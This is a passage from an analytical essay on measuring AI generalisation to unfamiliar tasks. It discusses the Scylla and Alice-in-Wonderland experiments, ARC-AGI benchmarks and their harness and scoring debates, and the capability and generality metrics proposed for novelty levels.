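The same caution applies to their results for leading models. DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini, all reasoning models from early 2025, started near perfect and fell towards zero as complexity increased. Nobody outside the companies knew how much the models had practised each level, so the curves show only how they responded to complexity. Some failures clearly had causes other than a missing method. In about 38% of its wrong responses at the lowest level, DeepSeek-R1 had reached the correct answer and then abandoned it. On matrix problems, it guessed more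 and calculated less as the level rose. Calculation fell from about 65% of its written reasoning at level one to under 40% at level seven, although its individual calculations became more accurate.

### Familiar and unfamiliar numbers

If researchers don't know what a model was trained on, they can ask it for typical examples. Qi and colleagues did this in Scylla, a test of 28 models. For each task, such as finding the smallest number in a list, they had a model generate at least 10,000 inputs. They treated the numbers in these inputs, most of which were between 0 and 100, as familiar. They then used numbers the model had not produced, up to 9,999, to make unfamiliar lists of the same lengths.

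Scylla has five levels of complexity, based on how fast the work grows as the list gets longer. In a list of ten numbers, finding the smallest takes nine comparisons. Finding three numbers that add up to a target can mean checking 120 combinations, and finding any number of them that do can mean checking 1,024 subsets. Qi and colleagues keep the lists short, so harder levels require more work but not much more reading.

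Qi and colleagues use the gap between a model's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data to estimate how much it relies on memorisation. For most models, the gap widened as tasks became more complex, peaked and then narrowed. The peak usually came at a higher level of complexity in larger models. They conclude that models rely on memorisation most at the peak, which they call the critical complexity, and that larger models can handle more complex tasks before they reach it.

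A gap of this shape can arise without any change in memorisation. Suppose a model gets 99%, 90%, 50%, 10% and 1% of familiar items right at the five levels, and unfamiliar numbers cut its odds of success to a third at every level. Its scores on unfamiliar items are about 97%, 75%, 25%, 4% and 0.3%, so the gap is about 2, 15, 25, 6 and 1 points. The gap has to be small when the model gets nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong. A stronger model's gap would also peak on harder tasks, simply because that is where its accuracy falls to the middle of the range.

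The handicap also partly reflects the length of the numbers. Nearly all the unfamiliar numbers have three or four digits, while most of the familiar ones have one or two. Adding four longer numbers leaves more room for mistakes, even for someone who has never seen either list. The familiar set is also only an approximation of what the model was trained on. A model asked for examples may produce short, tidy numbers because people usually write examples that way, even if it was trained on many longer ones.

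The results still separate models clearly. Qi and colleagues give each model a score of

*U* − max(0, *F* − *U*),

where *F* is its accuracy on familiar data and *U* its accuracy on unfamiliar data. Three of the models scored as follows:

| Level, with an example | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the smallest number | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2. Sort the numbers | 0.39 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
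| 3. Find three numbers with a given sum | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| 4. Find four numbers with a given sum | −0.01 | 0.46 | 0.95 |
| 5. Find a subset with a given sum | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.68 |

The score can never be higher than *U*, so o1-mini, an early reasoning model, must have got about 95% of the unfamiliar items right at level four. Its gap barely changed across the levels. These results are strong evidence against the view that language models in general fail on unfamiliar numbers. Oddly, though, a model with 60% accuracy on both kinds of data scores 0.6, while one with 90% on familiar data and 60% on unfamiliar data scores 0.3, although it does just as well on unfamiliar data.

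### Alice's brothers and sisters

Some experiments make the change as small as possible. *Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) uses one short problem, in which Alice has N brothers and M sisters and the model has to work out how many sisters one of her brothers has. If all the children have the same parents, the answer is M + 1, because Alice is also her brother's sister. The researchers wrote four versions with different small numbers and ran each at least 30 times per model and prompt type.

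Most of the models first tested answered correctly less than 20% of the time. The best, GPT-4o, averaged 65%, and Claude 3 Opus averaged 43%. Success rates varied widely with the numbers of brothers and sisters. GPT-4 was almost always wrong when Alice had four sisters and one brother, and almost always right when she had one sister and four brothers. With 60 attempts at each version, chance would typically shift a success rate by only about six points. The most common mistake was to count Alice's sisters but not Alice herself.

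Nezhurina and colleagues checked whether the models had misread the text or could not add by keeping the opening sentence and changing the question. They asked how many siblings Alice has, how many brothers her sister has, and how many girls there are in total. The same models answered nearly all of these correctly, although the last question has the same answer as the original, M + 1. The models could therefore do the arithmetic and count Alice as a girl, but they did not reliably count her among her brother's sisters.

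Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the models have severe deficits in generalisation and basic reasoning, though they don't claim that reasoning is absent. Correct answers from the stronger models usually came with correct reasoning. The swings show that a model was not applying one rule to all four versions. They don't show how performance changes with novelty, because nobody has established that one version is more novel than another.

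The numbers may also matter more than the researchers acknowledge. In a variant that added "Alice is female", GPT-4o did well on the two versions in which Alice has fewer sisters than brothers and badly on the two in which she has more. Four versions are too few to establish a pattern, but a change that makes no difference to a person could make a problem harder for a particular model.

### Separating novelty from difficulty

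A score may fall after a change to the task because the new version is less familiar, harder, or more awkwardly worded. Obfuscated Blocksworld has the same ambiguity, because a person would also find it harder to plan with misleading names for the moves. To separate these effects, researchers need a model for which the changed task is familiar.

In an invented example, one model practises on octagons and an otherwise identical one on twelve-sided figures. The first solves 90% of octagon problems and 50% of twelve-sided ones, while the second solves 70% of the twelve-sided ones. Of the first model's 40-point drop, 20 points reflect difficulty, because even the second model, which practised on twelve-sided figures, solves only 70% of those problems. The other 20 points reflect novelty. This calculation assumes that practice was equally effective for both models.

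Researchers can also make the new task easier than the old one. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, models trained on strings of four letters failed on strings of three as well as five. They added or removed letters so that their outputs matched the training length. A shorter string involves less work, so extra difficulty cannot explain the failure on three letters. That failure is therefore better evidence about novelty than results from any test in which the more novel tasks are also longer.

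When researchers cannot control a system's training, the best substitute is a comparison task with similar demands, such as the question about the total number of girls in Alice's family. This can rule out particular explanations for failure, like poor arithmetic, but it cannot measure how many points the system lost because of novelty.

### When the new becomes familiar

Each training run changes which problems are out of distribution. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released shortly after Nezhurina and colleagues published their first problem, answered three of its four versions correctly every time. They then tried a variant they had not yet published. Alice and Bob are sister and brother, Alice has three sisters and Bob has six brothers, and the model has to say how many brothers Alice has. The answer is seven, Bob's six brothers and Bob himself. On this variant, the model's success rate fell sharply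 and again varied with the numbers in the problem.

Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was trained on the published problem or something like it. To test whether this could produce the same pattern, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on problems made from the published template. After training, Llama went from almost no correct answers to nearly all correct on most versions of the original problem, but it still did badly on the variant. The experiment shows that the explanation is possible, but doesn't establish that it is true of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose training data are closed.

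Other gains are harder to explain this way. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from September 2024, almost always solved the original problem, the variant with Bob, and a much harder problem about cousins. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus solved less than 20% of the cousin problems. But on another problem, about overlapping circles of colleagues, o1-preview's success rate varied from below 60% to above 80% when only one number changed. A later version of the paper, *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, reports the deficit in "most" leading models, including the reasoning models DeepSeek R1 and o1-mini. The earlier abstract had said "all".

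The newest leading models in the results described here date from the first half of 2025. *The Generalization Spectrum* is from 2026, but it uses models with only 4 and 8 billion parameters. These results therefore cannot establish how far the best models of 2026 generalise. There is some reason to expect better results from them, since Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) notes that a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026. This is evidence against the claim that such models can never get beyond familiar exercises, but one success is not enough to determine how often they do so or how far the solution lay from their training.

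The Alice problem has been public since 2024, so a newer model's high score on it could reflect practice, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's may have. A useful rerun would keep the same steps in novelty but use new problems, which the researchers would have to keep private until the test was over.

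## Tests built from unseen tasks

When testers cannot measure how far a task is from a model's training, they can try to ensure that the task is new to the model. They write new tasks, keep them secret until the test, and limit the knowledge needed to solve them. The best-known tests of this kind come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which Chollet published with his definition of intelligence in 2019. Leading AI models' scores on its second and third versions have since risen from very low to over 90%. People disagree about how much of that rise reflects generalisation power.

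### The puzzles and the knowledge they need

An ARC task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each grid up to 30 by 30 cells. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In an invented example, the first grids contain blue outlines, some closed and some with a gap. In the second grids, the closed outlines are filled with yellow and the others are unchanged. The solver then gets a new grid with five outlines and has to fill the closed ones with yellow.

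Solving this puzzle requires no schooling, only the ability to see each outline as an object and tell inside from outside. ARC Prize calls such abilities core-knowledge priors, a term based on the work of the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. People have them at birth or acquire them very early, with little teaching. They include recognising objects that persist and move, basic geometry, simple physics such as gravity and bouncing, and seeing that some things pursue goals. The newest ARC tasks avoid numbers, letters, pictures of real things such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go".

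A task that needs only knowledge everyone shares can still be easier for a system that has other knowledge. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* claims that no prior knowledge or learned heuristics help with the original puzzles, but it also explains that training on millions of similar puzzles can remove most of the need to adapt. These claims contradict each other, because practice on similar puzzles is a form of prior knowledge.

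The second safeguard is secrecy. ARC has public tasks and two hidden sets. The foundation tests commercial models on the semi-private set. It has to send these tasks to the companies that run the models, so there is a small risk of leaks. It reserves the fully private set for competitions, whose entries run without internet access.

Chollet made ARC's hidden puzzles different from the public ones, but he acknowledged in 2019 that ARC does not quantify how much generalisation it requires. A score therefore measures the share of new puzzles a system solved, but not how new they were.

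### Three versions

The first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, remained unsolved for years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, the top score reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which a model trains further during the test on the examples in each puzzle. Reasoning models from OpenAI then made rapid progress. As of March 2026, language models that answer without first working through the problem still did badly, so knowledge absorbed from text was not enough on its own.

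ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids but made the puzzles harder, for example by requiring several rules in sequence. People take about 300 seconds on a typical task, compared with 30 for the first version. The foundation tested the tasks on more than 400 untrained people to make sure all were solvable. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025, and its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% in July 2026. Competition entries, which have far less computing power, also improved. Chollet and colleagues report a winning score of 24% for 2025. According to a press release from the 2026 winners, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), they scored 91.25% and four teams passed 85%.

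ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has at most five keys, an undo button and a way to click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. Each game has several levels, which combine in new ways what the player has learned. According to *Schema* (2026), the 25 public games have 183 levels in total. Each hidden set has 55 games, which the foundation deliberately made harder than the public ones and gave different mechanics. To rule out lucky wins, it also tested the games with random players and allowed at most one success in 10,000 attempts at a level, with a looser limit for the easy first level.

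The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that for each game, at least two of the ten people who tried it completed every level. The average person does worse. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but the foundation's claim still doesn't mean that a typical person can solve every game.

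The table shows scores on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that sets its memory, tools and number of attempts during a test.

| Model | Date of report | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
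| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

The December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on the foundation's annual results. The first row reflects a change in the scoring. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a score of only 0.25% for Opus 4.6 at launch, when the foundation compared models with the second-best of ten people. The foundation later switched to comparing them with someone nearer the middle.

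### Scoring by actions

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't simply count completed levels. It compares the number of actions an agent used with a human baseline, roughly the median number among the people who completed the level:

level score = (human actions / agent's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15.

The formula printed in the paper applies the 1.15 limit before squaring, which would allow scores up to 1.32, but the text gives 115% as the maximum. Each level's weight equals its number, so later levels count for more. The game score is the weighted average of the level scores, but it can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

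Suppose an agent plays a game with five levels and fails the last one:

| Level | Human actions | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 2 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 5 | 40 | not completed | 0 | 5 |

The weighted scores add up to 4.03 and the weights to 15, so the agent scores 27%. If it had matched the human baseline on the first four levels, it would have scored 67%. An agent that completed all five levels with twice as many actions as the baseline would score 25%. Like Chollet's formula, this rule combines reach with efficiency, so an agent that completes the whole game can score lower than one that doesn't.

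Actions are counted as experience here, because each one can reveal something about the game. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains that restarting a level also counts as an action. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that an agent can do any amount of internal computation between actions without lowering its score. Chollet's formula also leaves out computation.

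Under this rule, slow play alone can't explain very low scores like those at launch. The foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so a completed level earns at least about 0.04. Opus 4.6 scored 0.005 overall, so it must have failed levels that carried at least seven-eighths of the weight.

### Memory and the harness

The highest number in the table, 100%, depends on the Provider Adapter harness. With the Standard harness, a model receives each frame as text and replies with a move and any notes to keep. OpenAI found that this harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold 42 frames at most.

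OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. The Provider Adapter harness gives a model the same kind of memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks. The costs per game below are the reported totals divided by 55, the number of semi-private games.

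| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7%, $475 | 98.6%, $315 |
| xhigh | 59.3%, $678 | 98.4%, $330 |
| high | 54.8%, $740 | 99.9%, $342 |
| medium | 38.6%, $874 | 98.4%, $351 |
| low | 17.5%, $694 | 98.0%, $387 |
| none | 35.2%, $905 | 96.7%, $426 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights the bottom row, where Astra, with the adapter and reasoning effort set to none, scored 34 points higher than it did at maximum effort without the adapter. TNW also criticises a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two models had used different harnesses. Its own launch coverage had included that comparison.

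The foundation argues that the Standard harness makes the comparison fair by giving every model the same minimal interface, and that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI replies that nobody uses its models the way the harness tests them. Chollet largely accepted this objection in a response quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contain knowledge about its format, but allows general settings that are open to every customer. He thinks companies can use different settings if they report the settings and the costs.

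Chollet's distinction seems right for measuring generalisation power. Hints about the games would add to a system's priors. Remembering its own reasoning gives a system no information about a game beyond what it had already worked out, and the human testers could remember their reasoning too. The adapter score is therefore the better estimate of what Astra can adapt to. The Standard score is more useful for comparing companies, although it partly measures how well a model takes notes.

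Vendors' own claims call for more caution. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, reports 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with its harness, against 30.16% on the official test. Outsiders can't access the hidden games, so this figure presumably comes from the public ones. To show how little a public score can mean, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying human moves.

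The harness cannot explain the rise in the Standard column, where OpenAI's models went from 0.4% for GPT-5.5 to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 62.7% for Astra. Better note-taking may account for some of the rise, but Sol scored only 38.3% on the easier public games even when it kept its reasoning, while Astra scored 99.9% on the hidden games.

### Practice on similar tasks

Another possible explanation is that companies trained their models on tasks like those in the tests. The foundation believes this happened with the grid puzzles, because Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' colour code unprompted. Competition teams do this openly. The 2025 winners, a team from NVIDIA, generated artificial puzzles and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on them.

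The 2026 results give stronger evidence that such practice works. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on one of the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboards. A model that small can hold little general knowledge, but it scored far higher than o3 had in May 2025, though possibly on different puzzles. A system that can do little except ARC puzzles could therefore get a middling score on ARC-AGI-2.

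Developers can also supply the knowledge by hand. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program that has no neural network and searches for short rules using pattern-matchers for core knowledge. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. They compare this with the best hidden-set scores of 2025, but the comparison favours their program because they could study the public puzzles while building it. When they combined the program with the 2025 winning entry, the combination scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard.

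The foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to make this kind of preparation harder. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one, while ARC-AGI-3 has more than four hidden games for every public one. In a report on an early round of the 2026 competition, ARC Prize notes that one entrant found that success on the public games poorly predicted success on the hidden ones. That entrant's best run used none of the extra machinery built around the model.

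The foundation also hired researchers to build harnesses for three public games and then tried these on the rest. With one harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation takes this as clear evidence that such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. But the paper lists neither game among the three targets, so the harness carried over to one but not the other.

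None of this rules out practice on imitation games, since any company could have generated thousands of them once the public games were out. The foundation tries to exclude specially prepared systems from its official leaderboard, but it cannot inspect how a closed model was trained. The results from July 2026 show, however, that practice with the puzzles was of limited help in the games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Even with its memory restored, it scored only 38.3% on the public games.

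The first scores on a new version are the best evidence of whether progress is general, because developers have had no examples to imitate. The ARC Prize Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. If the models that now score near 100% on ARC-AGI-3 score only a few per cent on it, much of their recent progress was specific to ARC-AGI-3's games. A high first score would be evidence of broader progress, provided the new tasks are really different.

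### Computation per task

More computation can also raise a score, because it lets a system test more possible rules against the examples before it answers. The 2025 competition winner spent about $0.20 per puzzle. Astra's best run with the adapter cost about $342 per game. The foundation paid its human testers $115 for a 90-minute session, or about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they completed. Astra therefore cost about 27 times as much per game as a person, before bonuses.

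How effort affects the score depends on the harness. With the Standard harness, raising the effort from low to max increased Astra's score from 17.5% to 62.7% and reduced the cost by about a third. The cost probably fell because a model that understands a game finishes it in fewer moves and so has fewer frames to process. With no reasoning, Astra scored twice as high as it did at low effort, which is hard to explain simply by the amount of computation. With the adapter, the effort setting changed the score by about three points at most.

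Extra thinking therefore helped most when the model had to reconstruct the game at every move. These figures compare versions of one model, so they do not show how much of the progress from one model to the next came from computation. They also do not measure the computing power used in training.

Whether computation should count against a system depends on what one wants to measure. Using more computation doesn't reduce how much novelty a system handled, but if two systems solve the same games and one costs 27 times as much, a buyer would want to know. The foundation's leaderboard shows cost alongside score for this reason.

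### Evidence of adaptation

The best evidence that Astra adapted to the games is how few actions it needed. With the adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. A system that only tried moves at random or searched blindly would have needed many more. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI systems to need more exploration than people even when they won.

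Astra's notes also suggest that it worked out rules. It developed a shorthand for each game, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to coloured mechanisms. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote small programs for individual games. For a maze with guards, it began with a route finder, then added programs for combat and for predicting the guards' movements. The human testers had no such tools, so their results are not comparable with Astra's in that test.

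A player could also be efficient because practice on similar games helps it recognise a mechanism sooner. The action count measures only experience within the test. In Chollet's terms, ARC-AGI-3 controls for experience much better than for priors.

Sources also disagree about what made the games hard. People see a picture, while the models get thousands of numbers. The foundation argues that perception wasn't the obstacle, because Opus 4.6 could nearly complete one game with the right hand-written strategy. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, not planning, governs results on ARC-AGI-3. If so, some of the improvement since March reflects better reading of grids. The foundation's example shows that a model can read one game well enough when told what to look for, which is easier than making sense of an unknown game.

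ARC's critics and its makers agree on some of its limits. ARC Prize describes the games as tightly bounded, with fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the real world. It calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence. ARC Prize also looks for tasks that are "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI", which partly explains why a new version starts with a large gap between human and AI scores. Neither the low AI score at launch nor the high one later is an average over all the unfamiliar tasks that people can do.

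I think the rise on ARC-AGI-3 reflects a real improvement in handling a broad family of unfamiliar games, though the harness made that improvement look more sudden than it was. We don't know how much of it came from practice on similar games, and the test cannot measure how different the hidden games are from what the models had learned.

### Competitions with fresh tasks

A hidden test set becomes less secure each time someone uses it. In a 2025 position paper, D. Sculley and colleagues proposed AI competitions as a better model for evaluation, because organisers have long experience of keeping answers from entrants. If every system faces the same new tasks at the same time, nobody can train on them first.

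The position paper represents a model's training examples as points surrounded by rings. Tasks in the inner rings closely resemble the training examples, and tasks farther out demand more generalisation. A new task can still lie in an inner ring. The school arithmetic problems that Zhang and colleagues commissioned to match GSM8K were all new, but they lay in the inner rings for any model that had trained on the original problems. Competition organisers can guarantee that a task is new to everyone on the day, but they need another way to determine which ring it belongs to.

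Fresh tasks also make progress harder to track. The rise from 24% to 91.25% in the ARC-AGI-2 competition is easy to interpret because the test stayed the same. If the organisers had written new puzzles for 2026, the second figure might have been higher partly because the puzzles were easier. They could have corrected for this by giving both sets to similar groups of people or by running an old system on the new puzzles.

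Competition scores reflect the entrants' efforts as well as their systems' abilities. The ARC Prize drew 3,543 teams for its puzzles and 4,923 for its games in 2026. Each team knew the format and could keep adjusting its system after seeing its score. With thousands of teams, the top score also benefits from luck. A winning entry is therefore weaker evidence of developer-aware generalisation than the same score from a general-purpose model that nobody had prepared for the test. This is why the foundation separates competition entries from commercial models on its leaderboard.

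### Problems nobody has solved

The most secure way to keep a test's answers hidden is to use problems that nobody has solved. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, published FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 unsolved problems named after the mathematician Paul Erdős. In a run with a fixed budget, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of them.

A correct solution to an open mathematical problem cannot be a copy of a known answer, unless an overlooked paper already contains one. But the method may still be familiar, as it is for adding two forty-digit numbers in base nine. A problem may be open because few people have tried it, it requires a very long calculation, or the right technique belongs to another field. A model that applies a standard technique to a neglected problem produces new knowledge without having to adapt very far.

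The amount of work people have already put into a problem is a rough guide to how much novelty its solution requires. If hundreds of specialists have tried the standard techniques on a famous problem for decades, a solution probably needs something they didn't have. An obscure problem might need only the standard techniques, because few people may have tried them on it. A score that counts every solved problem equally ignores this difference.

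Failures are even harder to interpret. People can solve each ARC game, so a failure shows that a system lacks something people have. When a system fails on an unsolved problem, it may have lacked a new idea, or the problem may be beyond anyone's methods. Astra's score of two out of 68 does not show which explanation applies to the other 66. The fixed budget at least makes models comparable, since without it a company with unlimited computing power could keep trying until something worked.

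By November 2026, reports of much larger mathematical successes had appeared. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that, on the same day, OpenAI and Anthropic independently published proofs of Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture about which calculations can be done efficiently. Both companies also published versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Three independent checking programs accepted Anthropic's version, but there was no public record of a full review by mathematicians. thezvi's *AI #196* reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

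If these proofs hold up, they are strong evidence against the idea that models can only repeat what they have seen, because generations of mathematicians had failed to find them. They are harder to turn into a measure, because ten solved problems could represent ten large steps or one large step and nine small ones. According to Root.cz, many of the new results rely on a shared framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are arrays of numbers that generalise matrices. Solving the first problem with such a framework may require a new idea, but applying the same method to nine more may be closer to routine work.

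Alpöge and Claude both worked on the Riemann proof, so judging how far Claude generalised would require knowing which ideas came from each. Computer checking can establish that a proof is correct, but not where its ideas came from or how new they were to the model.

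## From many results to one figure

A count of solved tasks doesn't reflect how novel each task was. If every task has a novelty level, a tester can measure how often the system succeeds at each level and find the level where its success rate falls below a chosen threshold. That level would be one way to define "the amount of novelty a system can adapt to".

### Success plotted against novelty

Experiments that raise novelty in steps supply a success rate for each of a few levels. To get a single figure from these rates, a tester can fit a falling logistic curve, an S-shaped line that runs from near 100% at low novelty to near zero at high novelty:

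success at novelty *n* = 1 / (1 + e^(*k*(*n* − *θ*))).

Here *θ* is the level at which the system succeeds half the time, and *k* sets how steeply the curve falls. Rearranging the formula gives the level for any other success rate *q*:

level = *θ* − ln(*q* / (1 − *q*)) / *k*.

Suppose two invented systems attempt the same number of tasks at each of four levels:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
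| Success at level 1 | 90% | 70% |
| Success at level 2 | 80% | 65% |
| Success at level 3 | 50% | 60% |
| Success at level 4 | 20% | 55% |
| Fitted steepness, *k* | 1.25 | 0.22 |
| 50% level, *θ* | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| 80% level | 1.9 | none on the scale |

B ranks higher if the required success rate is 50%, and A ranks higher if it is 80%. The ranking changes at about 62%, where the two curves cross near level 2.6. A mathematician who can check every proposed proof might accept 50%, but someone who has to act on an answer without checking it might want 99%, which neither system reaches at any level.

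B's 50% level is also an extrapolation. The test stopped at level 4, where B still succeeded 55% of the time, so its success rate might drop to 50% at level 5 or not until level 10. Testers can avoid this problem by adding tasks at higher levels of novelty until every system fails most of them.

B's failures at level 1 may have little to do with novelty. If it often misreads instructions, it will lose about as many points on familiar tasks as on new ones. One could correct for this by dividing each system's success rate at level 4 by its rate at level 1. This gives 22% for A (20/90) and 79% for B (55/70), which makes B look far better. But a system that succeeds 5% of the time at every level would get 100%, so this ratio is not enough by itself.

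### Capability and generality

The 50% level says nothing about how steeply a curve falls. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, use one number for how far a system gets and another for how consistently it gets there. They plot average success *ψ* against difficulty *h*. Capability, Ψ, is the area under the curve:

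Ψ = ∫ *ψ*(*h*) d*h*.

They then calculate a quantity *M*, which grows when the successes lie at higher difficulties, and use it to define spread, *S*, and generality:

*M* = ∫ *h* × *ψ*(*h*) d*h*,

*S* = √(2*M* − Ψ²),

generality = 1 / *S*.

For a given capability, spread is smallest when all the successes are on the easiest tasks. If a system solves every task up to difficulty 3 and none beyond it, then Ψ is 3, *M* is 4.5 and *S* is 0, so its generality is infinite. Its capability is then enough to tell which tasks it solves.

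The formulas work with any scale on the horizontal axis, so we can apply them to the novelty levels of A and B. If each level is one unit wide, A has a capability of 2.4 and a generality of 0.83, while B has a capability of 2.5 and a generality of 0.55. B's capability is slightly higher, but A's record is a much better guide to which tasks it will solve. These figures exclude any success beyond level 4. If B's fitted curve continued past that level, B's capability would be about 6.

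In the original experiments, separating capability from generality revealed some specialists. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 48 people with 12 computer systems on letter series, in which the solver supplies a missing letter. They measured difficulty with a computable relative of algorithmic complexity. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions had high capability but were less general than most of the people, because they solved hard series of that kind but failed easy series with other patterns. The same analysis also identified human specialists, since 13% of the 496 people who attempted a set of mazes did worse on the easier ones.

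The metric is based on difficulty, but a measure of generalisation power has to be based on novelty. A system that had practised every task in a test could be perfectly general by this definition without having adapted to anything. The experiments covered only skills the subjects already had. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest that the metrics could also apply to learning new tasks, where difficulty would depend on how much help the learner gets and which earlier skills the task requires. They describe this as a research programme for years to come.

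Replacing difficulty with novelty would turn capability into a measure of reach, though not of efficiency.

### Rating tasks on general scales

Both approaches need a level for each task. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; final version in *Nature*, 2026) sets out to provide levels for any task written in text. Its collection, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), contains 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks. The language model GPT-4o rated every question on 18 scales from 0 to "5 or above", following a written rubric with three example questions for each level.

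Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two, volume and atypicality, measure features that make a question harder without demanding more of any ability. Volume rises with the time a competent person would need to answer. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an exercise with ten simple additions, marked correct only if every answer is right. A system that gets each addition right 95% of the time would pass the whole exercise only about 60% of the time. A separate rating, unguessability, records how unlikely a guess is to succeed.

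In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues tie the levels to how rare success is among people. At level *l*, a sample of about 10^*l* people has a 95% chance of including at least one who answers correctly. By that rule, about a quarter of people succeed at level 1 and about 3 in 10,000 at level 4. In an example from the 2025 preprint, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. The preprint suggests that this may be level 4 for understanding other minds, which fits the rule badly because most five-year-olds can answer it.

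To measure an ability, the researchers take one scale at a time. At each level, they keep only the questions on which no other demand is rated higher. They then calculate the model's success rate at each level and fit a logistic curve. The ability is the level at which the curve predicts 50% success, or equivalently the area under the curve. For knowledge of natural science, this left 3,785 questions. Llama-3.1-405B succeeded on 62% of them, and its ability was 4.3.

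This figure is more stable than an average score. Repeating the 699 level-5 questions 500 times would lower Llama's average to below 40%, but its success at each level and its ability would stay the same. Adding new models to the study would not change Llama's ability either. Many older methods from psychology estimate question difficulty and test-takers' ability together, so their results can shift when the group of test-takers changes.

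Ability estimates above the top level are less reliable because the researchers assume that success falls to zero at an imaginary level 20 and give that point half the total weight in the fit. This assumption largely determines where the curve crosses 50% for a model that still succeeds 90% of the time at level 5, but it has little effect for a model that fails most questions there.

### Atypicality as a scale of novelty

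The atypicality scale comes closest to what a measure of generalisation power needs. It rates how unlikely a question is to have appeared in sources such as the internet, textbooks and tests. Zhou and colleagues included it because a model may succeed on a common question only because it has memorised it.

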